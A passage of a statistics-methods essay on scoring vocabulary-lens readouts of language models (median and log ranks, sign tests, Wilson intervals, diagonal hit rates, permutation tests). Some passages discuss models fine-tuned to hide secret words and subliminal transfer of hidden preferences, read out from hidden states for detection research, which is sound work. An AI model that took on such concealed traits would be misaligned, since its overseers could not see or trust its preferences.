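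The median of the five ranks doesn't change if another rank changes but stays on the same side of the median, so the worst prompt could have rank 60 or 20,000 without affecting it. The median can change a lot when the ranks near the middle are far apart, as 3 and 40 are here. When the prompt at rank 3 moves to 300, the median jumps to 40. With an even number of prompts, the median also depends on the scale used to average the two middle ranks. If a sixth prompt had rank 60, the middle ranks would be 3 and 40, and the median would be 21.5 on the ordinary scale but about 11 on a log scale.

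Every prompt's rank affects the geometric mean, but only moderately. With five prompts, making any one rank ten times larger multiplies the geometric mean by about 1.6, whether that rank goes from 1 to 10 or from 2,000 to 20,000. The geometric mean is less sensitive than the arithmetic mean to a single very bad rank, but is still affected by it.

The mean reciprocal rank depends mostly on the prompts with the best ranks. In the first row, the three best account for nearly 99% of it, so moving a prompt from rank 60 to rank 20,000 would barely change it. But moving one prompt from rank 1 to rank 3, which might take only a tiny change in logit, lowers it from 0.37 to 0.24.

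Some tools list only the top 100 tokens, so an investigator knows only that a missing target ranked below 100th. The median is still usable if more than half the prompts have known ranks. The mean and the geometric mean can't be calculated without the missing ranks, and substituting 101 would make prompts where the target ranked far lower look much better than they are.

The choice of average matters in large samples too. Mazaheri compared 200 passages under an instruction that required the model to identify the language and under the control instruction. The difference between the instructions peaked at layer 26 by average percentile, which is a rescaled arithmetic mean of ranks, and at layer 41 by average log rank, which is the logarithm of their geometric mean. Under the first instruction, the geometric mean rank of the language's name was 17 times better than under the control at layer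 26 and about 3,200 times better at layer 41. More prompts would not have settled the disagreement over layers, because the two averages weight different parts of the ranking.

### The dispute over averaging reciprocal ranks

Researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search engines, have argued for years over whether to average reciprocal ranks. TREC's *Reciprocal Rank*, a slide from a long-running series of search evaluations, takes the reciprocal rank of the first correct response to each question, or 0 if there is none, and averages over questions. It lists "averages well" among the score's advantages. *Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided* (Fuhr, 2018) argues that the measure violates basic requirements for a metric.

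The objection to averaging reciprocal ranks is that it treats a fall from rank 1 to rank 2 as equal to a fall from rank 2 to not appearing at all. Both lower the score by 0.5, but nothing in the ranking shows that the two losses are equal.

Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, put the objection more generally. They want a comparison that is true on one scale to remain true after any permissible change of scale. In their example, Paris has a lower mean temperature than Rome in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Its geometric mean, however, is higher than Rome's in Celsius (5.40 against 5.27) and lower in Fahrenheit (46.74 against 48.17), so that comparison depends on the units. For data that have only an order, any rescaling that keeps the order is permissible. Such a rescaling can change which set of data has the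 higher mean, but not which has the higher median.

The choice of summary can change which of two lenses looks better. In an invented example with five prompts, lens A gives the ranks 1, 2, 3, 40 and 20,000, and lens B gives 4, 4, 5, 30 and 60. Lens A has the better median (3 against 5) and mean reciprocal rank (0.37 against 0.15), while lens B has the better mean (21 against 4,009) and geometric mean (11 against 22). An investigator who chose the summary after seeing these numbers could report either lens as better.

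Moffat (2023), in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*, defends averaging. The salaries of two assistant professors and a full professor can be averaged even though their job titles can't, and even if the salary steps are unequal. Similarly, Moffat argues, researchers may average any scores they assign to search results if they can argue that the scores reflect what the results are worth to users. Reciprocal rank would suit users who value a first-place result ten times as much as one in tenth place. Ferrante and colleagues note that Sakai also considers averaging legitimate. By November 2022, a major conference's reviewer guidelines addressed the disagreement.

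Both sides agree that ordered data have a median but no mean, and that conclusions can change with the scoring rule. They disagree about whether a good argument for the rule is enough to justify it. For vocabulary readouts, it is reasonable to follow Moffat and require such an argument, but arguments about search users don't automatically apply. Reciprocal rank fits a claim that someone glancing at the top few tokens would see "river". Log rank is easier to defend for a claim about how strongly the hidden state favours "river", because it follows the logit fairly closely near the top of the vocabulary ranking.

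There is also a practical objection to reciprocal rank. Diaz (2023), in *Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation*, describes evidence that it is brittle when used to tell systems apart, and adds that this is worse when the systems are already very accurate. That would apply to two good lenses that both usually rank the target between 1 and 3.

### What five prompts can establish

The sample median of 3 in the first row estimates the median over all prompts of that kind. If the five prompts are a random sample, each has an even chance of ranking above or below the true median. The sample's range misses the true median only if all five fall on the same side, which happens with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, so the range covers the true median 93.75% of the time. Here the range is 1 to 20,000, so the data are compatible with a typical rank anywhere from excellent to useless.

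The sign test uses the same arithmetic to compare two lenses or conditions. It counts the prompts on which each one does better, then calculates how often fair coin flips would be at least as lopsided. With five prompts, the two-sided p-value is 0.0625 even when one side does better on all of them, so no result can reach the usual threshold of 0.05. With six prompts, the lowest possible p-value is 0.031.

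| Quantity | Five prompts | Six prompts |
|---|---|---|
| How often the sample's range covers the true median | 93.75% | 96.9% |
| Smallest possible p-value in a two-sided sign test | 0.0625 | 0.031 |
| 95% Wilson interval for three hits | 23% to 88% | 19% to 81% |
| 95% Wilson interval if every prompt is a hit | 57% to 100% | 61% to 100% |

The sixth prompt therefore changes what an investigator can conclude about medians and about results where every prompt goes the same way, but it makes little difference for hit rates. All six prompts must agree to keep the p-value at or below 0.05, and an investigator needs nine before one can go the other way. Nine is also the smallest number of prompts at which the range left after dropping the best and worst ranks covers the median at least 95% of the time.

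The last two rows of the table concern hit@k, which counts each prompt as a success or failure. The usual interval for a success rate, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which describes averages of large samples. For three hits in five, the interval runs from 17% to an impossible 103%. For five hits in five, it has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty, since a lens with a true hit rate of 70% would get five out of five about 17% of the time.

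Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data, where they knew the true success rate. They drew 100 success rates and simulated 200 datasets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The 95% CLT intervals contained the true rate too rarely, only 92.5% of the time even at 100 questions. The Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%, did well at every size, and so did a Bayesian interval that treats all success rates as equally likely beforehand. For three hits in five, the Bayesian interval is 22% to 88%, almost the same as Wilson's. Narrowing the margin to about ten percentage points either side would take more than 90 prompts.

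The bootstrap also did badly in these simulations. It resamples the observed data with replacement and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. With few prompts, it has too little data to draw from. If all five prompts are hits, every new sample contains five hits, and the interval is again 100% to 100%. For the ranks 1, 2, 3, 40 and 20,000, about a third of the new samples leave out the 20,000 and have a mean of at most 40, while the others have a mean of at least 4,000. The resulting 95% interval for the mean runs from about 2 to 12,000 and mostly reflects how often the 20,000 was drawn. For the median, the bootstrap's 95% interval is the full range from 1 to 20,000, which covers the true median only 93.75% of the time.

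### Comparing two lenses on the same prompts

If two lenses are applied to the same prompts, an investigator should compare their ranks prompt by prompt, because some prompts are hard for every lens and this comparison removes the effect of that shared difficulty. In these invented results, the J-lens gives a better rank than the logit lens on all six prompts.

| Prompt | Logit-lens rank | J-lens rank | Ratio |
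|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 30 | 12 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 90 | 40 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 700 | 250 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 2,400 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 20,000 | 9,000 | 2.2 |

Treated as separate samples, the two columns overlap almost completely. A rank-sum test, which checks whether one sample tends to have higher values than the other, gives a p-value of about 0.70. The ratios, however, all lie between 2.0 and 2.8, a range that covers the true median ratio 96.9% of the time, and the sign test gives a p-value of 0.031. Removing any one prompt would raise this p-value to 0.0625.

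A score with a cutoff would not have shown the difference. Each lens gives a top-ten rank on one of the six prompts, so both have a hit@10 rate of one in six.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of pairing for comparing language models and gives a formula for its benefit. For scores A and B on the same n questions, the variance of the average difference is

(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n

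where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when both models find the same questions hard. If the two scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. Miller bases his standard errors on the CLT, which is reasonable for the benchmarks of thousands of questions that he mostly discusses, but not for six prompts. In simulated paired comparisons of hits and misses, Bowyer and colleagues found that all the non-Bayesian intervals they tried covered too rarely in small samples.

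Pairing also works for comparing instructions. Mazaheri ran each passage under five instructions and compared the results within each passage. The bootstrap then resampled whole passages, keeping each passage's five readings together, and the 200 passages were enough for this.

### Layers, positions and paraphrases are not new prompts

Suppose an investigator reads five prompts at eight layers each, and the J-lens beats the logit lens in all 40 readings. Treating these as 40 independent wins gives a two-sided sign-test p-value of about two in a trillion. But neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so a prompt that favours the J-lens at one layer probably favours it at the next. For a claim about new prompts, the sample size is still five, and the same test can't give a p-value below 0.0625. Readings at different positions in a prompt aren't independent either, because they share a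 text and attention carries information between positions.

Paraphrases usually share the fact that makes the target easy or hard to read, so they usually aren't independent prompts. Miller describes a similar case, a maths benchmark whose 2,500 questions are 250 questions in ten languages. Grouping the translations of each question raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points, so the 2,500 questions were about as informative as 700 independent ones. For a benchmark with many questions about each passage of text, the correct standard error, which groups questions by passage, was three times the naive one.

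*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect by repeatedly drawing test sets from a maths benchmark that generates many variants of each problem template. The standard deviation of the model's score was 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. In the ten-template case, 95% intervals that treated the problems as independent covered the true score only 51% of the time.

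A standard formula shows how much repeated readings are worth. If each source supplies V readings, n readings in total are worth about

n / (1 + (V − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ is the correlation between readings from the same source. For the maths templates, Qiu estimated it at 0.74. With that value, five prompts in ten paraphrases each would be worth about 6.5 independent prompts, not 50. In a coding benchmark with tasks from 12 software repositories, ρ was typically only about 0.04, and 50 readings with that correlation would be worth about 38. Nobody should assume either value for lens ranks, so an investigator has to estimate ρ from separate prompts. When it is high, extra paraphrases add very little. At 0.74, going from five variants per template to ten lowers the standard deviation by only 2%.

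The safest analysis is to average the log ranks within each prompt family and treat each average as one observation. Bootstrapping whole families is also common, but it fails when there are few of them. In Qiu's tests, the bootstrap intervals covered the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results or a pilot study, preferably with at least 15 sources, and widens the interval accordingly. This brought coverage close to 95% for scores based on average success, but not for pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Lens evaluations that take the best of many layers also need only one success, so the correction may not work for them.

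The right unit to count depends on the claim. Five prompts about the Danube can support a claim about how a model handles the Danube, but they count as one example for a claim about rivers. For a claim about language models in general, the unit is the model. It can also be a training checkpoint. Bersia and Gaintseva trained classifiers to identify a model's secret word from its hidden states, with nearly perfect accuracy. But the training and test sets included examples from the same fine-tuned models, so, as they point out, the classifiers might have learned to recognise individual models instead of words.

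### How to report the result

An investigator should choose the summary before running the lens and explain why it fits the claim. A sensible default is to put ranks on a log scale and summarise them with the median or geometric mean. Reporting a second summary also helps, as long as the first remains the main one. For example, Bersia and Gaintseva report the median rank of the secret word alongside its mean probability, so readers can see if the typical rank is poor even when a few prompts with very high probabilities raise the mean.

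A report on a small sample should include the individual ranks. A plot with one dot per prompt on a log axis takes little space and shows whether a median of 3 comes from ranks of 2, 3 and 4 or from 1, 3 and 20,000. If two lenses are applied to the same prompts, a line should join the two dots for each prompt. The caption should state the unit of replication and the number of units, for example "six prompts about six rivers, eight layers averaged within each prompt", rather than "48 readings".

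The summary needs an interval suited to the sample size. The sample's range works for a median from six to eight prompts, and a Wilson interval works for a hit rate. With five prompts or fewer, presenting the readouts as individual cases is more honest than summarising them. Running more prompts is also an option and usually takes little effort.

For the six invented prompts above, the report would give all 12 ranks and a median ratio of 2.2, with a 96.9% interval of 2.0 to 2.8. These results would support the claim that the J-lens ranks "river" higher than the logit lens does on prompts of this kind. But the J-lens ranked "river" 40th or worse on four of the six prompts, so the results would not show that it reliably ranks the word near the top.

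## Counting wins on the diagonal: what chance produces

Many experiments have several conditions, each with its own target token. A researcher might ask a model to think about one of four concepts while it copies an unrelated sentence, inject one of nine concept vectors into its residual stream, or fine-tune several copies of it to have different traits. The researcher then claims that the readout matches each condition to its target token.

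### The table and the count

With K conditions and K matching tokens, the scores form a K-by-K table. Each row is a condition, each column is a token, and each cell holds that token's score in that condition. The matching pairs lie on the diagonal. A row is a hit if its matching token scores highest among the K tokens, and the diagonal hit rate is the number of hits divided by K. The logits in this example are invented.

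| Concept to hold in mind | "river" | "bread" | "music" | "winter" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 6.1 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.4 | river |
| bread | 4.8 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 3.9 | bread |
| music | 4.2 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 4.0 | music |
| winter | 4.5 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 5.1 | music |

Three of the four rows are hits, so the diagonal hit rate is 75%.

The count is appealing because it needs no threshold, unlike hit@k, and reduces the whole experiment to one number. It compares scores only within a row, so it doesn't matter if one condition produces larger logits than another. However, as with any short list of candidates, the winner may rank thousands of places down the full vocabulary.

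Neuroscientists have long used the same count, which they call identification accuracy. Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*, scanned two people while they looked at 1,750 photographs, and fitted a model that predicts how the visual cortex responds to any picture. They then showed each person 120 new photographs and correlated each measured response with all 120 predictions. The prediction for the correct photograph had the highest correlation 110 times for one person and 86 times for the other.

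In 2015, Finn and colleagues applied the method to people instead of pictures. They recorded how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together, then looked for the same person's pattern in a scan from another session. According to the review *Brain Fingerprinting* (2025), they picked the right person from more than 100 participants over 90% of the time when participants were resting, and 54% to 87% of the time during tasks.

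### One hit on average, for any pattern of winners

To find out what chance produces, keep the scores and the row winners as they are and assign the K condition labels to the rows at random. Suppose a token wins c of the K rows. Its label lands on one of those rows with probability c/K, which is therefore the probability that this token produces a hit. In the invented table, "river" and "bread" each win one row, "music" wins two and "winter" wins none, so the expected number of hits is

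1/4 + 1/4 + 2/4 + 0 = 1

Every row has one winner, so the values of c add up to K and the sum is 1. The expected number of hits is therefore 1, whatever the size of the table or the pattern of winners.

The spread around 1 does depend on the pattern. If token j wins c_j rows, the variance of the number of hits is

(K² − Σ c_j²) / (K(K − 1))

| Pattern of row winners | Variance |
|---|---|
| Every row has a different winner | 1 |
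| Winners are independent, and every token is equally likely to win | 1 − 1/K on average |
| One token wins every row | 0 |

If "music" won all four rows, for example, exactly one row would have the label "music" under any shuffle of the labels, so the count would always be one hit and could not provide evidence. In the table above, the variance is (16 − 6)/12, or 0.83.

### Exact probabilities for small tables

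A permutation test compares the observed number of hits with the number under every relabelling. The invented table has 24 relabellings, and two of them, the original and the one that swaps "music" and "winter", give three hits. Three hits out of four therefore have a p-value of 2/24, or 0.083, so a hit rate of 75% isn't significant at the usual 0.05 level.

The next table gives exact probabilities for cases where every row has a different winner. The last column shows the binomial formula, which treats each row as a separate guess with a 1/K chance of success.

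| Conditions | Hits | Random relabelling | Binomial formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1/6 = 0.167 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 4 | 1/24 = 0.042 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 3 or more | 11/120 = 0.092 | 0.058 |
| 5 | 5 | 1/120 = 0.008 | 0.0003 |
| 6 | 4 or more | 16/720 = 0.022 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 4 or more | 0.019 | 0.013 |

The two columns differ most in the smallest tables. With three conditions and three different winners, two hits force the third, so a perfect score is much less surprising than three independent correct guesses. The binomial probability, 1/27, is the probability that three random winners all differ (6/27) times the probability that they then match the labels (1/6). Using 1/27 therefore counts the variety of the winners as evidence of matching, but winners can differ for other reasons, such as each condition using a different passage of text.

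Four hits always reach the 0.05 threshold, because the probability of four or more under random relabelling is at most 1/24 for any pattern of winners and any number of conditions. Three hits usually don't reach it, and with three conditions no result can.

In larger tables, the distribution of chance matches hardly changes with table size. Statistics Views' *Layman's abstract for Canadian Journal of Statistics paper on statistical tests* reports Zeyi Wang and colleagues' finding that a Poisson distribution with mean 1 is a nearly universal approximation for such match counts. It gives three or more hits a probability of 0.080, and four or more a probability of 0.019, whether there are 10 conditions or 120. Kay and colleagues could therefore have rejected chance with only four correct photographs out of 120, a hit rate of 3.3%.

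When there are too many relabellings to list, researchers sample them. *Connectome-based predictive modeling of grip strength*, which matched participants' scans from an auditory task with their scans from a visual task, used 1,000 random shuffles of the participants' labels. Five conditions have only 120 relabellings, so a program can try them all and compute an exact p-value.

### What random relabelling assumes

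The test assumes that the labels are exchangeable, meaning that if the readout is unrelated to the labels, every assignment of labels to rows is equally likely to produce the observed table. A low p-value is evidence against that assumption, but it doesn't show that the readout distinguishes the individual concepts, because the labels may be related to the rows in some other way.

The conditions may fall into categories. Suppose there are three animals and three emotions, and the lens can detect only the concept's category. If each of the three tokens in that category is equally likely to win, the expected number of hits is two, and four or more occur in 10% of experiments, compared with at most about 2% under pure chance. Rejecting chance would be correct, but it would be false to claim that the lens can distinguish a cat from a dog. Shuffling labels only within each category tests that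 claim. There are 36 such relabellings, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/36, or 0.028.

The same problem arises with families in brain imaging. Wang (2020), in *Statistical Analysis of Functional Connectivity in Brain Imaging*, ran the matching on two groups of 20 different people, so no correct match was possible. In separate simulations, each person in one group had an identical twin, a fraternal twin, another sibling or a random stranger in the other group, and Wang compared the number of matches with the Poisson distribution. Statistics Views warns that clustering by family or demographics can make the test significant in an unintended way, and recommends follow-up studies of these factors.

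Experiments that ask a model to hold a concept in mind usually name the concept in the prompt, so a lens that only displays words from the prompt could score a hit in every row. This is a realistic worry because *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that a bare mention of a concept can bring it up almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. One solution is to name all K concepts in every prompt and vary only which one the model is told to think about.

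Exchangeability also fails if the investigator chooses the matching tokens after seeing the table. Replacing "winter" with "snow" because "snow" wins the winter row adds a hit that random relabelling doesn't account for. If a condition has several prompts, the shuffle has to keep them together under one label.

### More conditions lower the hit rate but strengthen the test

Adding a condition gives every matching token another competitor, which lowers the hit rate expected by chance and also the hit rate of a lens that works. To see by how much, suppose that all the scores in a row have independent bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1, and that the condition raises the matching token's score by d. If that score comes out at x, each of the other K − 1 scores is lower with probability Φ(x), so all of them are lower with probability Φ(x)^(K−1). Averaging over x gives the probability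 of a hit:

∫ φ(x − d) Φ(x)^(K−1) dx

For two conditions and d = 1, this is 0.76. The next table keeps d at 1 and treats the rows as independent.

| Conditions | Hit rate by chance | Actual hit rate | Expected hits | Probability of four or more hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 76% | 1.5 | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 1.9 | 0% |
| 4 | 25% | 55% | 2.2 | 9% |
| 5 | 20% | 49% | 2.5 | 18% |
| 10 | 10% | 34% | 3.4 | 46% |
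| 20 | 5% | 23% | 4.6 | 70% |

The lens is equally good in every row of this table. As conditions are added, its hit rate falls from 76% to 23%, but its expected number of hits rises, while the number expected by chance stays at one. An experiment with five conditions would therefore usually miss a real effect of this size.

Using more prompts per condition also helps. Averaging n independent prompts multiplies d by √n, so four prompts in each of five conditions raise d from 1 to 2, the hit rate from 49% to 79%, and the probability of four or more hits from 18% to 71%. Twenty conditions with one prompt each need the same number of readings and do about equally well. Kay and colleagues got their rates of 92% and 72% by averaging responses over 13 viewings of each photograph. With single viewings, the rates were 51% and 32%.

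Hit rates from tables of different sizes aren't directly comparable. More than a year after the first experiment, Kay and colleagues retested one participant and identified 12 of 12 new photographs. That doesn't show an improvement on the original 110 of 120, because each photograph had 11 competitors instead of 119. When they increased the number of candidates for this participant from 100 to 1,000, accuracy fell only from 92% to 82%. *Image identification from brain activity using the population receptive field model* reports a similar pattern with a weaker method. Accuracy was about 38% for random sets of 45 photographs, or 17 times the chance rate, and about 29% for sets of 200, or 58 times the chance rate.

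*Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini, 2017) shows that this relationship doesn't require normally distributed scores. For any reading, let U be the share of all possible competing labels that the correct label outscores. The expected accuracy with k labels is then the average of U^(k−1), and the integral above is the special case where U = Φ(x). The proof assumes that the labels are a random sample from some population and that each label's score doesn't depend on which others are in the set. A lens satisfies the second assumption, because a token's logit stays the same whichever tokens the investigator compares it with. The random-sample assumption is doubtful when someone has picked the concepts by hand.

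Their method can also scale a large table down to the size of a smaller one by averaging over all the smaller sets of competitors. For example, if a matching token comes second among ten, a random set of four competitors leaves out the one token that beats it with probability 5/9, so that row would count as 0.56 of a hit in a five-condition comparison. Averaging works only for smaller tables, because estimating accuracy for more labels than the study included requires a model of how U varies.

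### Lens experiments that come close to this design

The published experiments most similar to this design use other scoring methods. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined models trained to have particular traits. One had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers, an effect known as subliminal learning. The study subtracted the original model's hidden states from the fine-tuned model's, turned the difference into tokens, and measured the share of the top 20 that were relevant to the training. Only one model had the preference for cats, so a diagonal table for subliminal learning would have had a single row. The study also included models trained to hide the word "smile", "leaf" or "gold", with one model per word in each of two model families. These could fill two three-by-three tables. A perfect score in one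 family would have a p-value of 1/6, and perfect scores in both would have a combined p-value of 1/36.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) takes the highest-scoring of K labels as the prediction. The experimenters injected a concept into one of five sentences and used the logit lens to see which sentence number scored highest at each layer. Accuracy was 28% at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, against 20% by chance. Rates of 28% and 72% can't come from a single table with five rows, so they must come from repeated trials. In a single table, 60% would be three hits out of five, and random relabelling would do at least as well 9% of the time if each row had a different top-scoring label.

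The most complete published table is in *Latent Introspection*, by Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026). They injected one of nine concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection. They gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts plus "no injection" and asked which one they had injected. They read the digits' scores with the logit lens at layer 62 of 64, leaving out "no injection". Every prompt named all nine concepts in a shuffled order, so neither the mention of a concept nor a preference for a particular digit could explain a match.

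| Concept | Share of its own row | Average share over all nine rows | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| programming | 99.7% | 43.0% | 2.3 |
| truth | 95.6% | 32.1% | 3.0 |
| love | 38.9% | 4.8% | 8.1 |
| music | 11.8% | 6.3% | 1.9 |
| fear | 10.2% | 1.6% | 6.6 |
| death | 5.9% | 10.7% | 0.6 |
| creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% | 3.4 |
| cats | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.1 |
| bread | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0 |

These figures are for a prompt that described the injection correctly and included a document arguing that models can introspect. Only programming and truth win their own rows, so the diagonal score would be two out of nine, which is weak evidence by itself. For example, if programming had won five rows and truth four, random relabelling would give two hits 28% of the time.

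Pearson-Vogel and colleagues instead report a mutual information of 1.05 bits, out of a possible 3.17. Mutual information measures how much the answer reveals about which concept was injected. The model favours "love" eight times as much when love is injected, which raises the mutual information even though "truth" still scores higher. But mutual information doesn't require correct answers. If the readout always gave "death" for fear and "fear" for death, the mutual information would be as high as if both were correct, while the diagonal count would record two misses.

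The diagonal also changes a lot with the prompt. With a more poetic question and a text about human introspection, the share for death in its own row rises from 6% to 89%, and the mutual information reaches 1.66 bits. This was the highest mutual information among 24 combinations of prompt and document, so selection may explain part of its lead. Even with this combination, the model never identified cats or bread. In the table above, programming and truth together receive 75% of the probability averaged over all nine injections, which gives them an advantage whichever concept the researchers injected.

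## How a dominant token distorts the diagonal, and what to compute instead

Dominant tokens, such as "programming" and "truth" in *Latent Introspection*, can distort any diagonal table, because some tokens usually score higher than others for reasons unrelated to the experiment. The diagonal hit rate compares different tokens within one condition, so it mixes these differences with the condition's effect.

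In an invented example, a researcher asks a model to hold one of four animals in mind and reads their logits at a middle layer. Without any instruction, the logits of "dog", "cat", "owl" and "fox" are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each instruction adds 1.5 to the logit of the animal it names and leaves the others unchanged.

| Condition | "dog" | "cat" | "owl" | "fox" | Row winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 6.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | dog |
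| cat | 5.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | dog |
| owl | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | dog |
| fox | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | dog |
| Column winner | dog | cat | owl | fox | |

"Dog" wins every row, so the diagonal's row score is 1 of 4, the same as chance. Its column score is 4 of 4, because every matching cell is the highest in its column. The instruction works equally well in all four conditions, but the row score misses the effect in three of them. The effect would have to exceed 2 logits for "cat", 4 for "owl" and 5 for "fox" for those rows to count as hits. The dog row would be a hit even if the instruction had no effect, so that hit is no more informative than the three misses.

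### Wins by a hundredth of a logit

The opposite error occurs when the baselines are nearly equal. Suppose all four tokens have a baseline of about 2 and the instructions have no effect. The researcher runs the experiment twice, with different wordings, and records how far the matching token leads the best of the other three.

| Condition | Lead in first run | Lead in second run |
|---|---|---|
| dog | +0.01 | −0.04 |
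| cat | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| owl | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| fox | +0.01 | −0.01 |

The first run scores 4 of 4 and the second scores 1 of 4. A lead of 0.01 counts as a full win, just as a lead of 3 would. Random relabelling gives the first run a p-value of 1/24, and replacing the count with the sum of the diagonal logits wouldn't change that, because when every matching cell is the highest in its row, any other labelling gives a lower sum, however small the leads are. The sizes of the leads are still worth reporting, because a reader who sees leads of 0.01 next to changes of up to 0.05 between runs will not trust the perfect score.

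### Changing the list of animals changes the hits

A row's result also depends on which other conditions the researcher included. The next table takes the original four animals, removes some, and then adds "bird", with a baseline of 7 and the same effect of 1.5.

| Animals in the experiment | Rows that are hits | Diagonal hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| dog, cat, owl, fox | dog | 25% |
| cat, owl, fox | cat | 33% |
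| owl, fox | owl, fox | 100% |
| bird, dog, cat, owl, fox | bird | 20% |

Removing "dog" and "cat" from the table changes the fox row from a miss to a hit, and adding "bird" changes the dog row from a hit to a miss, even though the hidden states stay the same. Removing a token because it ranks first in every row is therefore a poor fix. The token with the next-highest baseline may take its place, and the removal lets the researcher improve the score after seeing the results.

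### Cancelling the baselines

A simple model of the table splits each cell into three parts:

M_ij = r_i + c_j + e_ij

Here M_ij is the logit of token j in condition i, r_i is the shift that condition i gives to every token, c_j is token j's baseline, and e_ij is the part specific to condition i and token j together. If the claim is true, e_ij should be larger when the condition and token match. Comparing cells within a row cancels r_i but not c_j, and comparing cells within a column cancels c_j but not r_i.

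Subtracting the row mean and the column mean from each cell, then adding back the mean of the whole table, cancels any offset shared by a whole row or column. For the dog condition and the token "dog", this gives 6.5 − 2.625 − 5.375 + 2.625 = 1.125. All four diagonal cells become 1.125 and all the others become −0.375, so the gap between them is still 1.5. With K conditions and an equal effect in each, the diagonal value is the effect times (1 − 1/K), so diagonal values from tables of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

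A pairwise contrast cancels the same terms using only two conditions:

C_ij = M_ii + M_jj − M_ij − M_ji

The contrast for "dog" and "cat" is 6.5 + 4.5 − 3.0 − 5.0 = 3. It is also 3 for every other pair, because each contrast adds the effects of two conditions. A contrast between two animals stays the same when the researcher adds a third animal, whereas a row win or a centred cell can change.

The mean of the diagonal minus the mean of all the other entries summarizes the whole table in one number, here 3.75 − 2.25 = 1.5. Neuroscientists use the same calculation to test whether brain activity distinguishes between stimuli. Nili, Walther and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring exemplar discriminability in brain representations*, call it the exemplar discriminability index. They compute it from dissimilarities, so they subtract the diagonal mean from the off-diagonal mean.

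These calculations give the same p-value in a permutation test because each is a fixed multiple of the difference between the diagonal and off-diagonal means. The average pairwise contrast is twice that difference, and the average centred diagonal cell is the difference times (1 − 1/K). Nili and colleagues note that the test can use the diagonal mean alone, because relabelling doesn't change the table's total. In the animal table, a relabelling with m matches has a diagonal mean of 2.25 + 0.375m. Only the original labelling has four matches, so the p-value is 1/24, or 0.042. The row count gives a p-value of 1 for the same table, because every labelling gives exactly one hit.

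An average can still hide differences between conditions. If the dog instruction had an effect of 6 and the others had none, the diagonal would again exceed the rest by 1.5 on average. The permutation test would give a p-value of 0.25, since 6 of the 24 labellings keep "dog" in its place. Listing the contrasts would show that the effect comes only from "dog", because the three pairs that include it have a contrast of 6 and the other three have 0.

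Scoring each row separately brings the token baselines back. *Localization and Functional Characterization of an Occipital Visual Word form Sensitive Area*, a brain-imaging study, did something similar with a four-by-four table of correlations, averaging each cell with its mirror image and then comparing each diagonal cell with the rest of its row. On the animal table, comparing each diagonal logit with the rest of its row gives 5.2, 2.5, −0.2 and −1.5, although all four effects are equal. Averaging the mirror images first narrows the spread, giving 3.3, 2.0, 0.7 and 0. These values average 1.5, but none is a good estimate of its own condition's effect.

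### When one condition raises every score

Column winners recovered all four effects in the animal table, but only because no instruction raised the scores of all the animals. If the fox instruction also added 4 to every score in its row, the row would become 9.0, 7.0, 5.0 and 5.5. The fox condition would then have the highest score in every column, and the column score would fall to 1 of 4. The row score would stay at 1 of 4, the centred values at 1.125 and −0.375, and every pairwise contrast at 3.

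Something like this happened in research on subliminal learning. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) propose that the effect depends on "entangled" tokens. On this account, raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain number tokens, such as "087", so a model trained on numbers written by an owl-loving model picks up the preference. For ten animals, they published how much a prompt telling the model to like that animal changed each number token's logit, compared with a neutral prompt.

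A forum post, *Was it owl a dream*, found that these changes depended mostly on the animal and very little on the number. For "peacock", the most affected tokens all rose by about 9, while the largest change for "octopus" was −0.06. In a table of these changes, every number would have a higher value for peacock than for octopus. Subtracting the neutral prompt removed each token's baseline but not the shift each animal gave to the numbers as a group. The post suggests that the entangled tokens may be just the upper tail of each animal's distribution, selected for their large changes, but describes the evidence, from one night's work, as inconclusive.

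Zur and colleagues also have evidence that avoids this problem. They counted how often each animal's entangled numbers appeared in that animal's training data and in the data for other animals, and found a diagonal pattern. A shift common to all numbers couldn't produce this pattern, because the datasets are lists of numbers and such a shift leaves each number's share unchanged. But the diagonal doesn't establish how the preference is transmitted. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* reports controlled experiments in which transmission didn't need global token entanglement, and attributes the effect to a few positions in the data where models with different preferences would have chosen different tokens.

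### What each repair assumes

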